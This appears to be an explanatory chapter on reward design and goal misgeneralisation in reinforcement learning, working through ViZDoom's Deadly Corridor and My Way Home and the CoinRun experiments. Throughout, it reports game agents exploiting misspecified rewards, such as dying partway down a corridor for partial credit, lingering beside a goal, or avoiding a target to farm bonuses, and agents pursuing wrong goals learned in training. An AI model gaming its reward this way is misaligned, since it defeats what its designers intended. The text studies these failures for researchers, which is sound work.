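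A reward that is poor for training may still be good for scoring an agent. In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models in 16 artificial game environments with frequent rewards, such as +1 for each target hit or coin collected. They then tested the models on ViZDoom maps not used in training, scoring both versions of Health Gathering with the usual +1 per tic and −100 for death. Reinforcement learning in the artificial games raised the smaller model's scaled survival score from 0.54 to 0.79 and the larger model's from 0.61 to 0.90.

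### Tuning rewards by trial and error

Designers usually choose values such as 5 or 100 for a medikit by trying them out. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports the same for all eight driving publications whose authors described their process. Those authors wrote a weighted sum of several terms and adjusted it until the agent's behaviour was satisfactory.

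The resulting numbers may suit only the settings the designer used. Kempka and colleagues gave 100 points for a medikit and used a discount factor of 1, so a medikit was worth as much as surviving 100 tics out of a possible 2,100. If someone used the same reward for an agent that makes a decision every tic and has a discount factor of 0.99, all its future living rewards would add up to at most 100 after discounting, and one medikit would be worth as much as surviving indefinitely.

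Booth and colleagues call this overfitting a reward function, and tested how common it is in their grid with food and water. They generated 5,196 reward functions, trained Q-learning agents ten times with each, and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents were fed during training. Then they changed a setting and ranked the functions again.

The rankings were almost unrelated. Booth and colleagues compared them using Kendall's τ, which, like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a τ of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. In a smaller test with 107 reward functions and four learning algorithms, τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

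Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since ten runs is a small sample. But the largest differences held up when Booth and colleagues repeated the experiments 1,000 times. One reward function gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With this function, agents were fed for around 94,000 steps during training at γ = 0.8 and for around 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

In their study of how people make these choices, 30 practitioners each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for finishing in the top ten. They tried about four reward functions each, and 97% added shaping rewards, even though every available algorithm could learn from the simple reward of 1 for each step the agent was fed.

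Booth and colleagues checked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. They retrained agents on every reward function these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier attempt did much better than the final choice with at least one algorithm. One participant had tried a reward function that kept agents fed for about 138,000 steps in training, but submitted one that kept them fed for only about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

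Of the participants' reward functions, 53% led to the wrong behaviour, most of them only when food and water were far apart. When the two were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the reward functions worked. A longer walk adds steps spent hungry or thirsty, and the rewards for those steps accumulate, which only 30% of the participants mentioned while they worked.

The study used one small task with a one-hour limit, and most participants were students, so the percentages may not carry over to professional projects. It still suggests that a designer should test a reward function with more than one map and more than one learning algorithm. It also supports Booth and colleagues' advice to keep two reward functions, one that defines the task and another that helps the agent learn, as Kempka and colleagues did with their medikits.

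Automating reward design does not remove the problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares systems that use a language model to write several reward functions, train an agent on each, and have the model revise the most successful ones. The researchers tested 30 ways of improving this procedure and found that only four clearly helped. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the model mostly adjusted the weights in a sum of reward terms. Such a system can also overfit to its learning algorithm, because it selects the reward function that works best with that algorithm.

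## Deadly Corridor: reaching the armour vest under fire

In Deadly Corridor, the agent has to reach an armour vest at the far end of a corridor and stay alive on the way. The reward covers both progress and survival, so it also determines how much progress makes up for a death.

### The corridor and its documented reward

The agent starts at one end of a corridor about 1,300 map units long. Six monsters with guns stand along the sides, and a green armour vest lies at the far end. The agent can move in four directions, turn left or right, and shoot. The episode ends when the agent takes the vest, dies or reaches the time limit.

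ViZDoom's documented reward is the distance the agent gains towards the vest, minus 100 if it dies. Killing a monster earns nothing, which is reasonable because the designer wants the agent to reach the vest, not to kill monsters. The agent still has a reason to shoot, since a dead monster cannot hurt it.

ViZDoom's developers expect the monsters to kill any agent that ignores them and runs straight for the vest, and they set the difficulty to 5, the highest level, to ensure this. This stops a runner from reaching the vest, but the agent can still gain from running because it keeps the reward for the ground it covered before dying.

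### What the script actually rewards

Researchers who have used the map describe its reward differently. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024), a study of agents that learn from recorded games, describes a reward for each step "based on the current coordinate of the agent", which runs from 0 at the start to 1,300 at the end. It also lists a 1,000-point reward for the vest that ViZDoom's documentation does not mention. Ouyang and colleagues list the agent's forward position and the same 1,000 points. *Automated Curriculum Learning by Rewarding Temporally Rare Events* (2018) used a modified version that gave 100 points for the vest and no reward for distance.

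| Source | Movement | Vest | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViZDoom | Change in distance to the vest | None listed | −100 |
| *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* | Based on current position | +1,000 | −100 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Forward position | +1,000 | −100 |
| *Automated Curriculum Learning by Rewarding Temporally Rare Events* | None | +100 | −100 |

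The agent's best policy depends on whether the reward is its position or the change in its position. If the reward were its position at every step, an agent standing one unit short of the vest would get 1,299 points per step. Taking the vest would give it 1,300 points for its position and 1,000 for the vest, but would end the episode. The best policy would be to kill the monsters, wait beside the vest until the last moment, and then pick it up. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting there forever would be worth about 129,900 points, so the vest bonus would have to be above 128,000 to make the agent take the vest at once.

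The game rewards the agent for how far it moves along the corridor in each step, not for its position. If it rewarded position at every step, an agent that crossed the corridor at a steady pace in 100 steps would score around 65,000, but published scores are all below 2,300. In logs of agents playing the map, the largest reward for a single step is about 1,010, which fits a bonus of 1,000 for taking the vest plus a few units of movement. With a position-based reward, the agent would receive 2,300 on that step.

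The two descriptions probably refer to the same rule. According to ViZDoom's *doom game*, the reward variable in a script is a running total, and each new reward covers only the tics since the last update. So if a script sets the variable to the agent's position, the agent receives the change in its position as reward. The rule can therefore be described in terms of position, based on the script, or change in distance, based on the rewards.

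The standard reward is the distance gained, plus 1,000 for the vest, minus 100 for death. Anyone who relies on the documentation can easily miss the vest bonus, and it changes which behaviour is best.

### Running and fighting compared

An agent that ignores the monsters, runs down the corridor and dies after 800 units has an undiscounted return of 800 − 100 = 700. If it instead stood at the start until time ran out, without being shot, its return would be 0. The death penalty outweighs the progress only when the agent dies in the first 100 units of the corridor.

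Now suppose another agent stops to shoot the monsters. With probability p it clears the corridor and takes the vest. Otherwise it dies early, 200 units in, for a return of 100. With no vest bonus, its average return is

1,300p + 100(1 − p)

This equals the runner's 700 when p is 0.5. The 1,000-point bonus raises the value of a successful run to 2,300 and lowers the break-even p to about 0.27.

More generally, if the runner dies after d units, the fighter's failed attempts end after f units, and the vest bonus is B, running and fighting give the same return when

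p = (d − f) / (1,400 + B − f)

The further the fighter gets before it dies, the less it gives up by fighting. These are the thresholds for a runner that dies at 800 units:

| Where the fighter dies if it fails | Threshold with no vest bonus | Threshold with a 1,000-point bonus |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57% | 33% |
| 200 units in | 50% | 27% |
| 400 units in | 40% | 20% |

The runner never gets the vest and never survives. A designer who wants both should prefer fighting whenever its chance of success, p, is above 0, so the reward is misspecified for every p between 0 and the threshold. The bonus narrows this range but does not eliminate it.

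The harm depends on the agent's skill, as it did for the car that could either stay parked or drive badly. In the middle row of the table, under either reward, an agent that can clear the corridor 60% of the time does best by fighting, and one that can clear it 20% of the time does best by running. At 40%, the agent does best by running under the documented reward and by fighting under the one in the script.

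Discounting makes running more attractive, because fighting takes time. At γ = 0.99, a delay of 100 decisions reduces the value of the vest bonus from 1,000 to 366.

The obvious remedy is to increase the penalty for dying. If P is the penalty and B is the vest bonus, the threshold is (d − f) / (1,300 + P + B − f), so adding a point to either has the same effect. To lower the threshold from 50% to 5%, P + B must equal 10,900.

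A large death penalty and a large bonus for reaching the vest have very different effects on an agent deciding whether to leave the start, and the bonus is the better choice here. With a death penalty of 10,900 and no bonus, the agent should stand still unless it has at least an 89% chance of reaching the vest. An agent in training succeeds far less often than that, so it would probably learn not to move. With a penalty of 100 and a bonus of 10,800, even a failed attempt that ends 200 units in earns more than standing still, so the agent has a reason to keep trying.

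### The indifference-point test

This calculation is an example of a more general check that Brad Knox and colleagues proposed in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. The designer picks three outcomes and puts them in order: worst, middle and best. The next step is to find the probability p at which the reward makes the agent indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and taking a gamble, with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. If R is the return from each outcome, the answer is

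p = (R_middle − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst)

The designer then decides whether that gamble is acceptable. People find it hard to judge whether −100 is the right reward for a death, but they can usually say whether they would accept a one-in-ten chance of success. Knox and colleagues applied the test to published reward functions for driving, using a crash, staying put and a successful trip as the outcomes. Under the functions they could test, a policy that crashed far more often than drunk teenage drivers would still score higher than one that stayed put.

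In Deadly Corridor, the designer might compare dying at the start, standing still for the whole episode, and taking the vest. The returns under the documented reward are −100, 0 and 1,300, so trying for the vest is worth the same as standing still when the chance of reaching it is 100/1,400, or about 7%. With the 1,000-point bonus, this indifference point is about 4%. An agent that follows this reward will therefore try for the vest even if it expects to die more than nine times in ten.

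Whether that is a mistake depends on what the designer wants. Death in a game only means a restart, so a designer who mainly wants to see the agent reach the vest may accept an indifference point of 4%. That figure is harder to reconcile with the aim of making sure the agent survives. The modified reward from 2018, which gives 100 for the vest and −100 for death, has an indifference point of 50%.

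The test can also show that the reward ranks the outcomes in the wrong order. Suppose the gamble's worse outcome is running 800 units and dying, rather than dying at the start. Running 800 units and dying earns 700, while standing still earns 0. Both outcomes of the gamble then earn more than standing still, so no probability makes the two options equal. A designer who values survival more than getting partway down the corridor has to change the reward function before asking about exchange rates.

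### Potential-based shaping

The distance reward resembles a kind of shaping that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives each state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

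F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As with the undiscounted health rewards in Health Gathering, all the terms between the first and last cancel when the extra rewards are added up. If the potential is zero whenever an episode ends, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every return from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

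Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping reward without this form makes the wrong policy optimal in some environment. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular game, but the designer has to check.

In Deadly Corridor, the natural potential is the distance the agent has gained, from 0 at the start to 1,300 at the vest. Without discounting, F is then the change in distance, which matches the game's reward until the episode ends. But the potential must be zero at the end. If the agent dies 800 units in, the potential falls from 800 to 0, and the formula requires a final shaping reward of −800, which the game leaves out.

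The next table compares the standard reward with one that follows the formula. Both include the vest bonus and the death penalty.

| Behaviour | Return in the game | Return with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still until the time limit | 0 | 0 |
| Die 200 units in | 100 | −100 |
| Run 800 units and die | 700 | −100 |
| Go 800 units and hide until the time limit | 800 | 0 |
| Take the vest | 2,300 | 1,000 |

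With potential-based shaping, an agent that runs gets no extra return for dying further along the corridor. Fighting gives a higher return than running whenever it has any chance of success, so the threshold falls to zero. The agent still receives a reward for each step forward while it is alive, which is the guidance shaping is meant to provide.

A designer could set the potential to minus the distance remaining, which is −1,300 at the start and 0 at the vest. An agent that died 500 units short would then receive 500 points on its last step. It would still gain nothing by dying early, because the shaping rewards in every run add up to 1,300.

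Discounting creates another difference. At γ = 0.99, an agent standing still 800 units in should receive a shaping reward of 0.99 × 800 − 800 = −8 per step, but the game gives it 0. While the agent is alive, the game's reward equals correct shaping plus a small living reward of 1% of its position per step. When the agent dies, it also keeps a reward equal to its full position.

The guarantee only preserves the ranking that the rest of the reward function produces, which in the documented version is just the death penalty. If a designer applied the formula to that version, taking the vest and standing still would both earn 0, and the agent would have no reason to go anywhere. The distance reward there is more than a learning aid because it is the only reward for reaching the vest.

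Without a vest bonus, a designer could instead take back the distance reward if the agent dies. Reaching the vest would then earn 1,300, standing still 0, and any death −100. This puts the three outcomes in the right order and removes the incentive to run. The agent could still earn 800 by hiding partway along the corridor and staying alive until time ran out.

### Adding rewards for kills, damage and ammunition

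People who train agents on this map often add their own shaping rewards. Common choices in shooters are rewards for kills and penalties for lost health or wasted ammunition. In *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games Using Curriculum Learning and Reward Shaping*, Khan, Muhammad and Naeem (2025) combined shaping rewards with a curriculum, where the agent trains on easier levels first. The hobby project *RL Doom* did the same.

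The run-or-fight calculation shows roughly what each would do. Suppose again that the runner dies at 800 units and an unsuccessful fighter at 200. The runner never fires. The unsuccessful fighter kills two monsters with six shots, while a successful one kills all six with 20 shots and loses half of its 100 health. Starting from the documented reward, with no vest bonus, the thresholds are:

| Change to the reward | Chance of success at which fighting matches running |
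|---|---|
| −5 for each shot | 56% |
| No change | 50% |
| −1 for each point of health lost | 48% |
| +1,000 for the vest | 27% |
| +100 for each kill | 25% |
| Distance gained subtracted on death | 0% |

Penalising shots makes the problem worse, because only the fighter shoots. Penalising lost health to encourage survival has almost no effect. Every agent that dies has lost all its health, so the penalty mostly acts as a second death penalty of 100, and a successful fighter also incurs part of it.

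Rewarding kills works better than one might expect. At 300 points per kill, an agent that kills two monsters and dies at 200 units already matches the runner's 700, so fighting is never worse than running. There are only six monsters, and once they are dead the way to the vest is clear. The same reward could go badly wrong on a map where new monsters keep appearing, because the usual danger of rewarding kills is that the agent will keep hunting monsters and neglect the goal.

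Giving 100 points for each monster shot still rewards a means rather than an outcome. An agent that slipped past all six monsters and reached the vest unharmed would receive 600 points less than one that shot them all, though the designer has no reason to prefer the second. Subtracting the distance on death removes the incentive to run and leaves the agent free to survive by any method.

### What trained agents have done

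Nobody appears to have trained the same agent under each of these rewards on Deadly Corridor and published how often it reached the vest. The evidence comes from separate projects that used different learning methods, and most of them report only scores.

*Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* is the most detailed study. A Decision Transformer is a neural network that learns from recordings of another agent. It predicts the next action from recent images and actions and the return it should aim for. The researchers trained an expert agent for 200 million frames with Sample Factory, a library for fast reinforcement learning, and recorded about a million frames of its play. They then trained several versions of the Decision Transformer on the recordings.

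The three versions with published figures averaged 12.28, 14.88 and 16.17, against a stated maximum of 22. These scores appear to be in hundreds, since a complete run earns about 2,300 points. A run that ends in death earns at most 1,200, so all three versions must have reached the vest at least some of the time.

The average scores are not enough to work out how often each version reached the vest, because a version that got further before dying could score higher than one that reached the vest more often. If every run ended in death or with the vest, the best version could have reached the vest in about 40% to 70% of its runs, depending on how far it got in the others. For the weakest version, the range is 3% to 55%.

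The researchers also examined the network during individual runs. In one run, the images that most influenced later actions were those in which the agent saw an enemy, fired at it and moved on, so at least in that run the agent was fighting its way along the corridor. It had learned to do this from the expert's recordings rather than directly from the reward, so the result does not show how easily an agent would discover the behaviour alone.

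The figures for *rl_course_vizdoom_doom_deadly_corridor*, a single agent trained with Sample Factory for an online course, look more like running. Its average score is 9.44, with a spread of 6.99. If these are also in hundreds and the spread is the standard deviation between runs, they fit an agent that takes the vest in about one run in five and otherwise dies around 680 units in. Other combinations of success rate and distance at death would fit nearly as well, since real failures do not all happen in the same place.

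The scores that Khan and colleagues report are even harder to interpret. Their agent, trained with proximal policy optimization, achieved best scores of 734, 1,576, 1,920, 2,280 and 1,605 on the five difficulty levels, from easiest to hardest. Under the game's own reward, a run earns at most 1,300 without the vest and about 2,300 with it, so no single run could score 1,576, 1,920 or 1,605. These three scores must be averages over several runs or include the added shaping rewards. In either case, the score of 1,605 on the hardest level doesn't show how often the agent survived.

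Benchmark scores can also obscure whether an agent reached the vest. Ouyang and colleagues divide Deadly Corridor returns by 1,000 before averaging them with scores from My Way Home, where finding the vest is worth about 1. An agent that runs 800 units and dies therefore scores 0.7, about 70% of the score for a success on the other map. Reporting the share of runs that end with the vest would avoid this problem.

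### Why an agent might keep running

An agent may run and die because doing so earns the most reward, or because it has never found a better strategy. The 1,000-point bonus makes the second explanation more plausible, since an agent that fought well would earn much more than one that only ran.

In *Reproducing the paper result of doom_deadly_corridor in VizDoom* (sjaelee25), a user of Sample Factory describes failing to reproduce the library's published score with a training run of 500 million steps. Someone who remembered the original experiment replied that results on this map had always varied a great deal. At first, an agent pressing random buttons almost never receives the higher rewards, and it cannot learn a behaviour it never observes. The person who replied thought the agent had most likely settled early on a mediocre policy and could not improve on it.

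The distance reward could help produce this kind of trap. An agent that has learned to run earns around 700. When it first tries stopping to shoot, it will probably aim badly and die early, earning perhaps 100. With the vest bonus, fighting has a higher average return than running only once it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. Until then, training pushes the agent back towards running, even though a good fighter would earn three times as much.

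The modified reward from 2018 creates a different problem because it discourages the agent from running for the vest. Running and dying earns −100 and standing still earns 0, so an attempt on the vest is better than standing still only if it succeeds more than half the time. An untrained agent almost never reaches the vest, so it learns from nearly all its early attempts to stay where it is. The researchers deliberately removed the distance reward to make the task harder and test a method that rewards the agent for rare events.

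The closest thing to a documented run-and-die policy is a warning from SeanCole02 in *doom-neuron*, a project that uses living nerve cells to play *Doom*. The project trains agents on five versions of the corridor. The first four get gradually harder, and the fifth is much harder than the rest. Agents trained on the easier versions may learn to run straight at the armour, which works badly on the fifth. SeanCole02 suggests adjusting how quickly agents move through the versions and continuing to train on the hardest one with smaller updates.

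This habit probably does not start with a wrong reward. On an easy level, an agent may be able to run the whole corridor and survive, which is what the designer wants and also earns the most reward. Running becomes a bad policy only when the monsters become more dangerous. SeanCole02 gives no figures for how often the habit occurs or how long it lasts.

The reward could still explain why the habit persists. On the hardest level, a runner that dies after 800 units still gets 700 points, which may be more than its first attempts at fighting would earn. If the game took away the distance points on death, the same run would earn −100, and the agent would lose nothing by trying something else. Training agents from the easier levels under both rules would show how much of the problem comes from the reward rather than the earlier practice.

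## My Way Home and CoinRun: when the reward is right and the behaviour is still wrong

In ViZDoom's My Way Home, the agent has to find a green armour vest in a set of connected rooms. The reward is correct, because no unwanted behaviour earns more than finding the vest, but many agents still never find it. An agent that does find it may have learned only to go to a particular room. Experiments with similar games show how that kind of mistake arises.

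### The reward and its margin for error

The map has nine rooms, each a different colour, joined by corridors. The agent starts in a random room, facing a random direction, and can turn left, turn right or walk forward. It gets +1 for reaching the vest and loses 0.0001 for every tic until then. The episode ends when the agent reaches the vest or after 2,100 tics.

An agent that never finds the vest has an undiscounted return of −0.21. One that reaches it on the last tic gets 0.79, and one that reaches it in 270 tics gets 0.973. Finding the vest always gives a higher return than not finding it, and finding it sooner raises the return slightly.

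A much larger time penalty would not change this ranking. In the grid with two exits, a large enough penalty per move sent the robot to the bad exit. My Way Home has no such exit, so the agent can stop the penalties early only by reaching the vest, and a larger penalty makes the vest more attractive.

A positive living reward can break the ranking. Suppose the agent is standing next to the vest and earns r for each step it waits. Taking the vest now is worth 1. Waiting one step and then taking it is worth r + γ, because the agent collects r and the discount reduces the vest's value to γ. Waiting is better when

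r > 1 − γ

If waiting one step pays, waiting another does too, so the agent should stay beside the vest until the episode is about to end.

At γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.01 per step, or 0.0025 per tic if the agent makes a decision every four tics. Health Gathering's living reward of 1 per tic is 400 times the per-tic threshold. Copying it into My Way Home would make standing next to the vest the best policy. Leaving out the minus sign in −0.0001 would do no harm at this discount factor, since the agent would earn only 0.0004 per step. With no discounting, the threshold is zero, so the missing sign would be enough to make the agent wait.

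### Never finding the vest

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained agents on three versions of this map that differed in where the agent started. In the easiest, it could start in any of 17 places, some of them close to the vest. In each of the other two, it always started in the same room, which was 270 steps from the vest by the best route in one version and 350 in the other. The only reward was +1 for the vest.

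A3C, a standard learning method, could learn from the random starts, but its success rate was 0% from both 270 and 350 steps away. Only the starting point had changed, so the reward function cannot explain the difference. TRPO, another method, averaged 26% from 270 steps away, with a median of 0%. At least half of its runs failed completely while others did fairly well, as one would expect if success depended on reaching the vest by luck.

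ViZDoom's time penalty does not help an agent in this position. Every episode without the vest has the same return, whether the agent explores five rooms or spends the whole minute pushing against a wall, so these returns provide no basis for favouring exploration during training.

Discounting weakens the signal. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 270 decisions away is worth 0.99²⁷⁰, or about 0.07. The true figure may be higher, because Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, used the same starting room and discount factor but repeated each action four times during training. If the 270 steps are tics, the vest is about 68 decisions away and worth 0.51. They do not say whether the steps are tics or decisions, but in either case an agent that never reaches the vest cannot learn its value.

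A designer could raise γ to make the distant vest count for more. At γ = 0.999, a vest 270 decisions away is worth 0.76. But the waiting threshold, 1 − γ, falls from 0.01 to 0.001, which leaves less room for error in the living reward.

### What exploration bonuses add

An exploration bonus is an extra reward for behaviour that is likely to take the agent somewhere new. It helps the agent find the vest but also gives it something else to pursue.

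Pathak and colleagues give the agent a bonus for what they call curiosity. They train one neural network to infer each action from the images before and after it. To do this, the network needs to represent the things the agent can affect and can ignore the rest. A second network uses that representation to predict what the agent will see next. The bonus is proportional to this prediction's squared error, so it is large in unfamiliar places and shrinks as they become predictable.

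With this bonus, the success rate from 270 steps away rose from 0% to 100%. From 350 steps away, two of the three runs (66%) achieved a perfect score. When Pathak and colleagues replaced the bonus with random numbers, no agent reached the vest, so extra reward alone was not enough.

The new incentive rewards the agent for finding things that are hard to predict. An agent that tried to predict every pixel would keep watching leaves move in the wind, although they have nothing to do with its task. To test this, Pathak and colleagues filled 40% of the image with white noise. Their full method still achieved a perfect score, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse. The bonus may also last longer than intended. *Using State Predictions for Value Regularization in Curiosity Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that, on this map, prediction error did not fall much during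 training.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel's method, RIDE, rewards the agent for changing what it sees. The bonus is the distance between the network's representations of two consecutive views, divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has visited the new state in that episode. Without the division, agents in a simpler grid game went back and forth between two very different states. The division makes the bonus for the hundredth visit a tenth of the bonus for the first, which weakens the incentive to loop but does not remove it. The bonus does not fade during training.

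A third approach counts how often the agent has seen each kind of place and gives a larger bonus for those it has rarely seen. Two views in a 3D game are almost never identical, so *Just Cluster It* (Wagner and Harmeling, 2024) groups similar views into clusters. The bonus is 0.1/√n, where n is the number of views counted in the cluster so far.

Random network distillation (RND) also rewards unfamiliar views. It trains one network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed, and uses the prediction error as the bonus. RND failed on this map in Raileanu and Rocktäschel's tests and in *Flow-based Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (2019), which repeated Pathak and colleagues' experiments from both starting rooms.

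| Bonus | New incentive | Start 270 steps away | Start 340–350 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (A3C) | None | 0% success | Never succeeds |
| Curiosity | Seek what is hard to predict | 100% success | Two of three runs succeed |
| Pixel prediction | The same, including noise | Succeeds | Never succeeds |
| RND | Seek unfamiliar views | Fails | Fails |
| RIDE | Make the view change | As good as curiosity | Worse than clustering |
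| Clustering | Visit rarely seen kinds of place | Learned in 1.5 million steps | Learned in 1.8 million steps |

Wagner and Harmeling report that RIDE and curiosity needed at least 5 million steps. Some of the difference may come from the learning algorithm, since they trained their own agent with PPO and the other two with IMPALA.

Any bonus that the agent can collect only while the episode continues acts like a positive living reward, so the waiting threshold applies to it too. The clustering bonus stays above 0.01 until a cluster has 100 views. At γ = 0.99, an agent beside the vest would do better to delay by a step if it could use that step to see a view from a less familiar cluster. This incentive soon fades because each episode adds hundreds of views to the counts.

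An agent in *Automated Curriculum Learning by Rewarding Temporally Rare Events* did start avoiding the vest. Instead of the game's own reward, the agent received a reward for each of 26 kinds of event, such as moving one unit or picking up armour. The reward for an event was 1 divided by its average count per episode over the last 100 episodes, up to a maximum reward of 100.

Suppose this agent takes the vest in every episode, after moving 20 units. The vest is then worth 1 and each unit of movement 0.05, so the agent earns 2 per episode. If it avoids the vest and moves 100 units instead, it earns 5. Late in training, the real agent learned to avoid the vest and keep moving around the maze. As it did so, movement became worth less and the vest worth more. The researchers expected the agent to go back to the vest eventually, and perhaps to keep alternating between the two behaviours.

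This did not affect the final result, because the researchers kept the version of the agent that scored best under the game's own reward. That version scored 97.89 with the vest worth 100, compared with 96.69 for an agent trained on the game's reward. Both started from random rooms and found the vest in nearly every test, so they differed mostly in how quickly they reached it. Each score comes from a single training run.

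### The vest or the room

The vest in My Way Home is always in the same room, so an agent that goes to that room without noticing the vest earns the same reward in every episode as one that looks for the vest. Since each room has its own colour, an agent could also learn to look for the colour of that room.

These goals would lead to different behaviour if a designer moved the vest to another room and left everything else unchanged. An agent that had learned to find the vest would keep searching when it found the usual room empty, while one that had learned the location would go to the old room and stay there or wander about. None of the exploration experiments above moved the vest, so we can't tell from their success rates which goal the agents learned.

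Something similar happened in Deathmatch, another ViZDoom scenario, when the available weapons changed. The agent trained on the game's reward had learned to fetch the plasma gun, the most powerful weapon on the map, and shoot from beside the place where it found the gun. *Automated Curriculum Learning by Rewarding Temporally Rare Events* tested this agent on maps with only one type of weapon. When the plasma gun was missing, the agent mostly circled the place where it used to be, and its average score fell from 4,611 to between 616 and 1,487, depending on the weapon. The agent trained on rare events, which had learned to use every weapon, scored higher on all four maps without the plasma gun.

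The plasma gun agent's behaviour may be goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal learned from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) contrasts this with a failure of capability, in which the agent stops behaving sensibly. Under the paper's definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns a low reward in new conditions and its behaviour is easier to explain as pursuing some goal than as a fixed set of reactions to its surroundings.

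They tested the definition on scripted walks through a 20-by-20 grid. Their method gave a 99.99% probability of pursuing a goal to a walker that always went to where the goal used to be, and 7% to one that had memorised a single route and otherwise moved at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, so there they had to judge the agent's goal from its behaviour.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal. It is unclear whether the plasma gun result meets this condition. The agent may have gone to the wrong place out of habit, or it may never have learned to fight with any other weapon.

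### CoinRun with the coin moved

CoinRun is a two-dimensional game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

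An agent can touch the coin by accident on its way to the end of the level, so some successes are weak evidence that it was looking for the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and included levels where the coin was invisible. The agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it was not looking for the coin.

The agent might have learned to move right or to go to the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting it pass through the wall, and it kept moving right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to these estimates. The agent had learned one wrong goal for choosing actions and another for predicting reward. "The agent's goal" is therefore a summary of its behaviour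 and need not correspond to any single thing inside the network.

Small changes to the training levels reduced the problem without changing the reward function. When just 2% of the levels had the coin in a random place, the agents went for it far more often. Shah and colleagues found that scattering the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

My Way Home is closer to another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. They trained it with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. A little variety did not help as much here. They placed the cheese at random within a gradually larger region around the corner, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A designer who moved the vest only between neighbouring rooms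 might have the same problem.

### Keys, shields and a misleading partner

In the coin and cheese experiments, the wrong goal matched the right one perfectly during training, but the match does not have to be perfect. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so an agent that collected every key would rarely have trouble finding a chest to open.

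Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory at the top of the screen. They had never rewarded the agent for collecting keys, whereas a designer who adds a reward for kills does reward a means to the goal. The agent had learned to value keys because collecting them led to reward so reliably.

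Shah and colleagues got a similar result by changing only the length of the episode. Their agent moves around a grid, earning +1 for each apple and −1 each time a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which give no reward but destroy a monster on contact. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and was tested on 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields and missed apples it could have eaten. By contrast, agents trained on 100-step and 200-step episodes picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random once the monsters were gone. In ViZDoom, the time limit is a line in the settings file, and few designers would think of it as part of the goal.

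Shah and colleagues also describe a case that nobody designed to go wrong. In a 3D world full of obstacles, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert partner sometimes showed the way and then disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

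At test time, the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner, collected repeated penalties and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually score 0 or 1. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, a capability failure that did much less damage.

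The reward may not be the only cause. The training also included a separate task in which the network predicted the partner's position. That task did not reward following the partner, but it could have made it easier for the network to rely on the partner.

### One fault or two

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from reward misspecification. An agent that exploits a misspecified reward scores highly on it, as the runner in Deadly Corridor does when it earns 700 points after dying 800 units in. If an agent instead learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, it scores poorly once conditions change, as when a CoinRun agent walks past the coin and earns nothing.

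There is a good argument that the line is less clear than this. An agent learns only from the rewards it receives during training, not from the rule that produces them. If Langosco and colleagues had rewarded the agent for reaching the end wall instead of the coin, it would have received practically the same rewards in every training level and probably learned the same behaviour. Most people would call that reward misspecified, yet it differs from the coin reward only in levels the agent had not seen.

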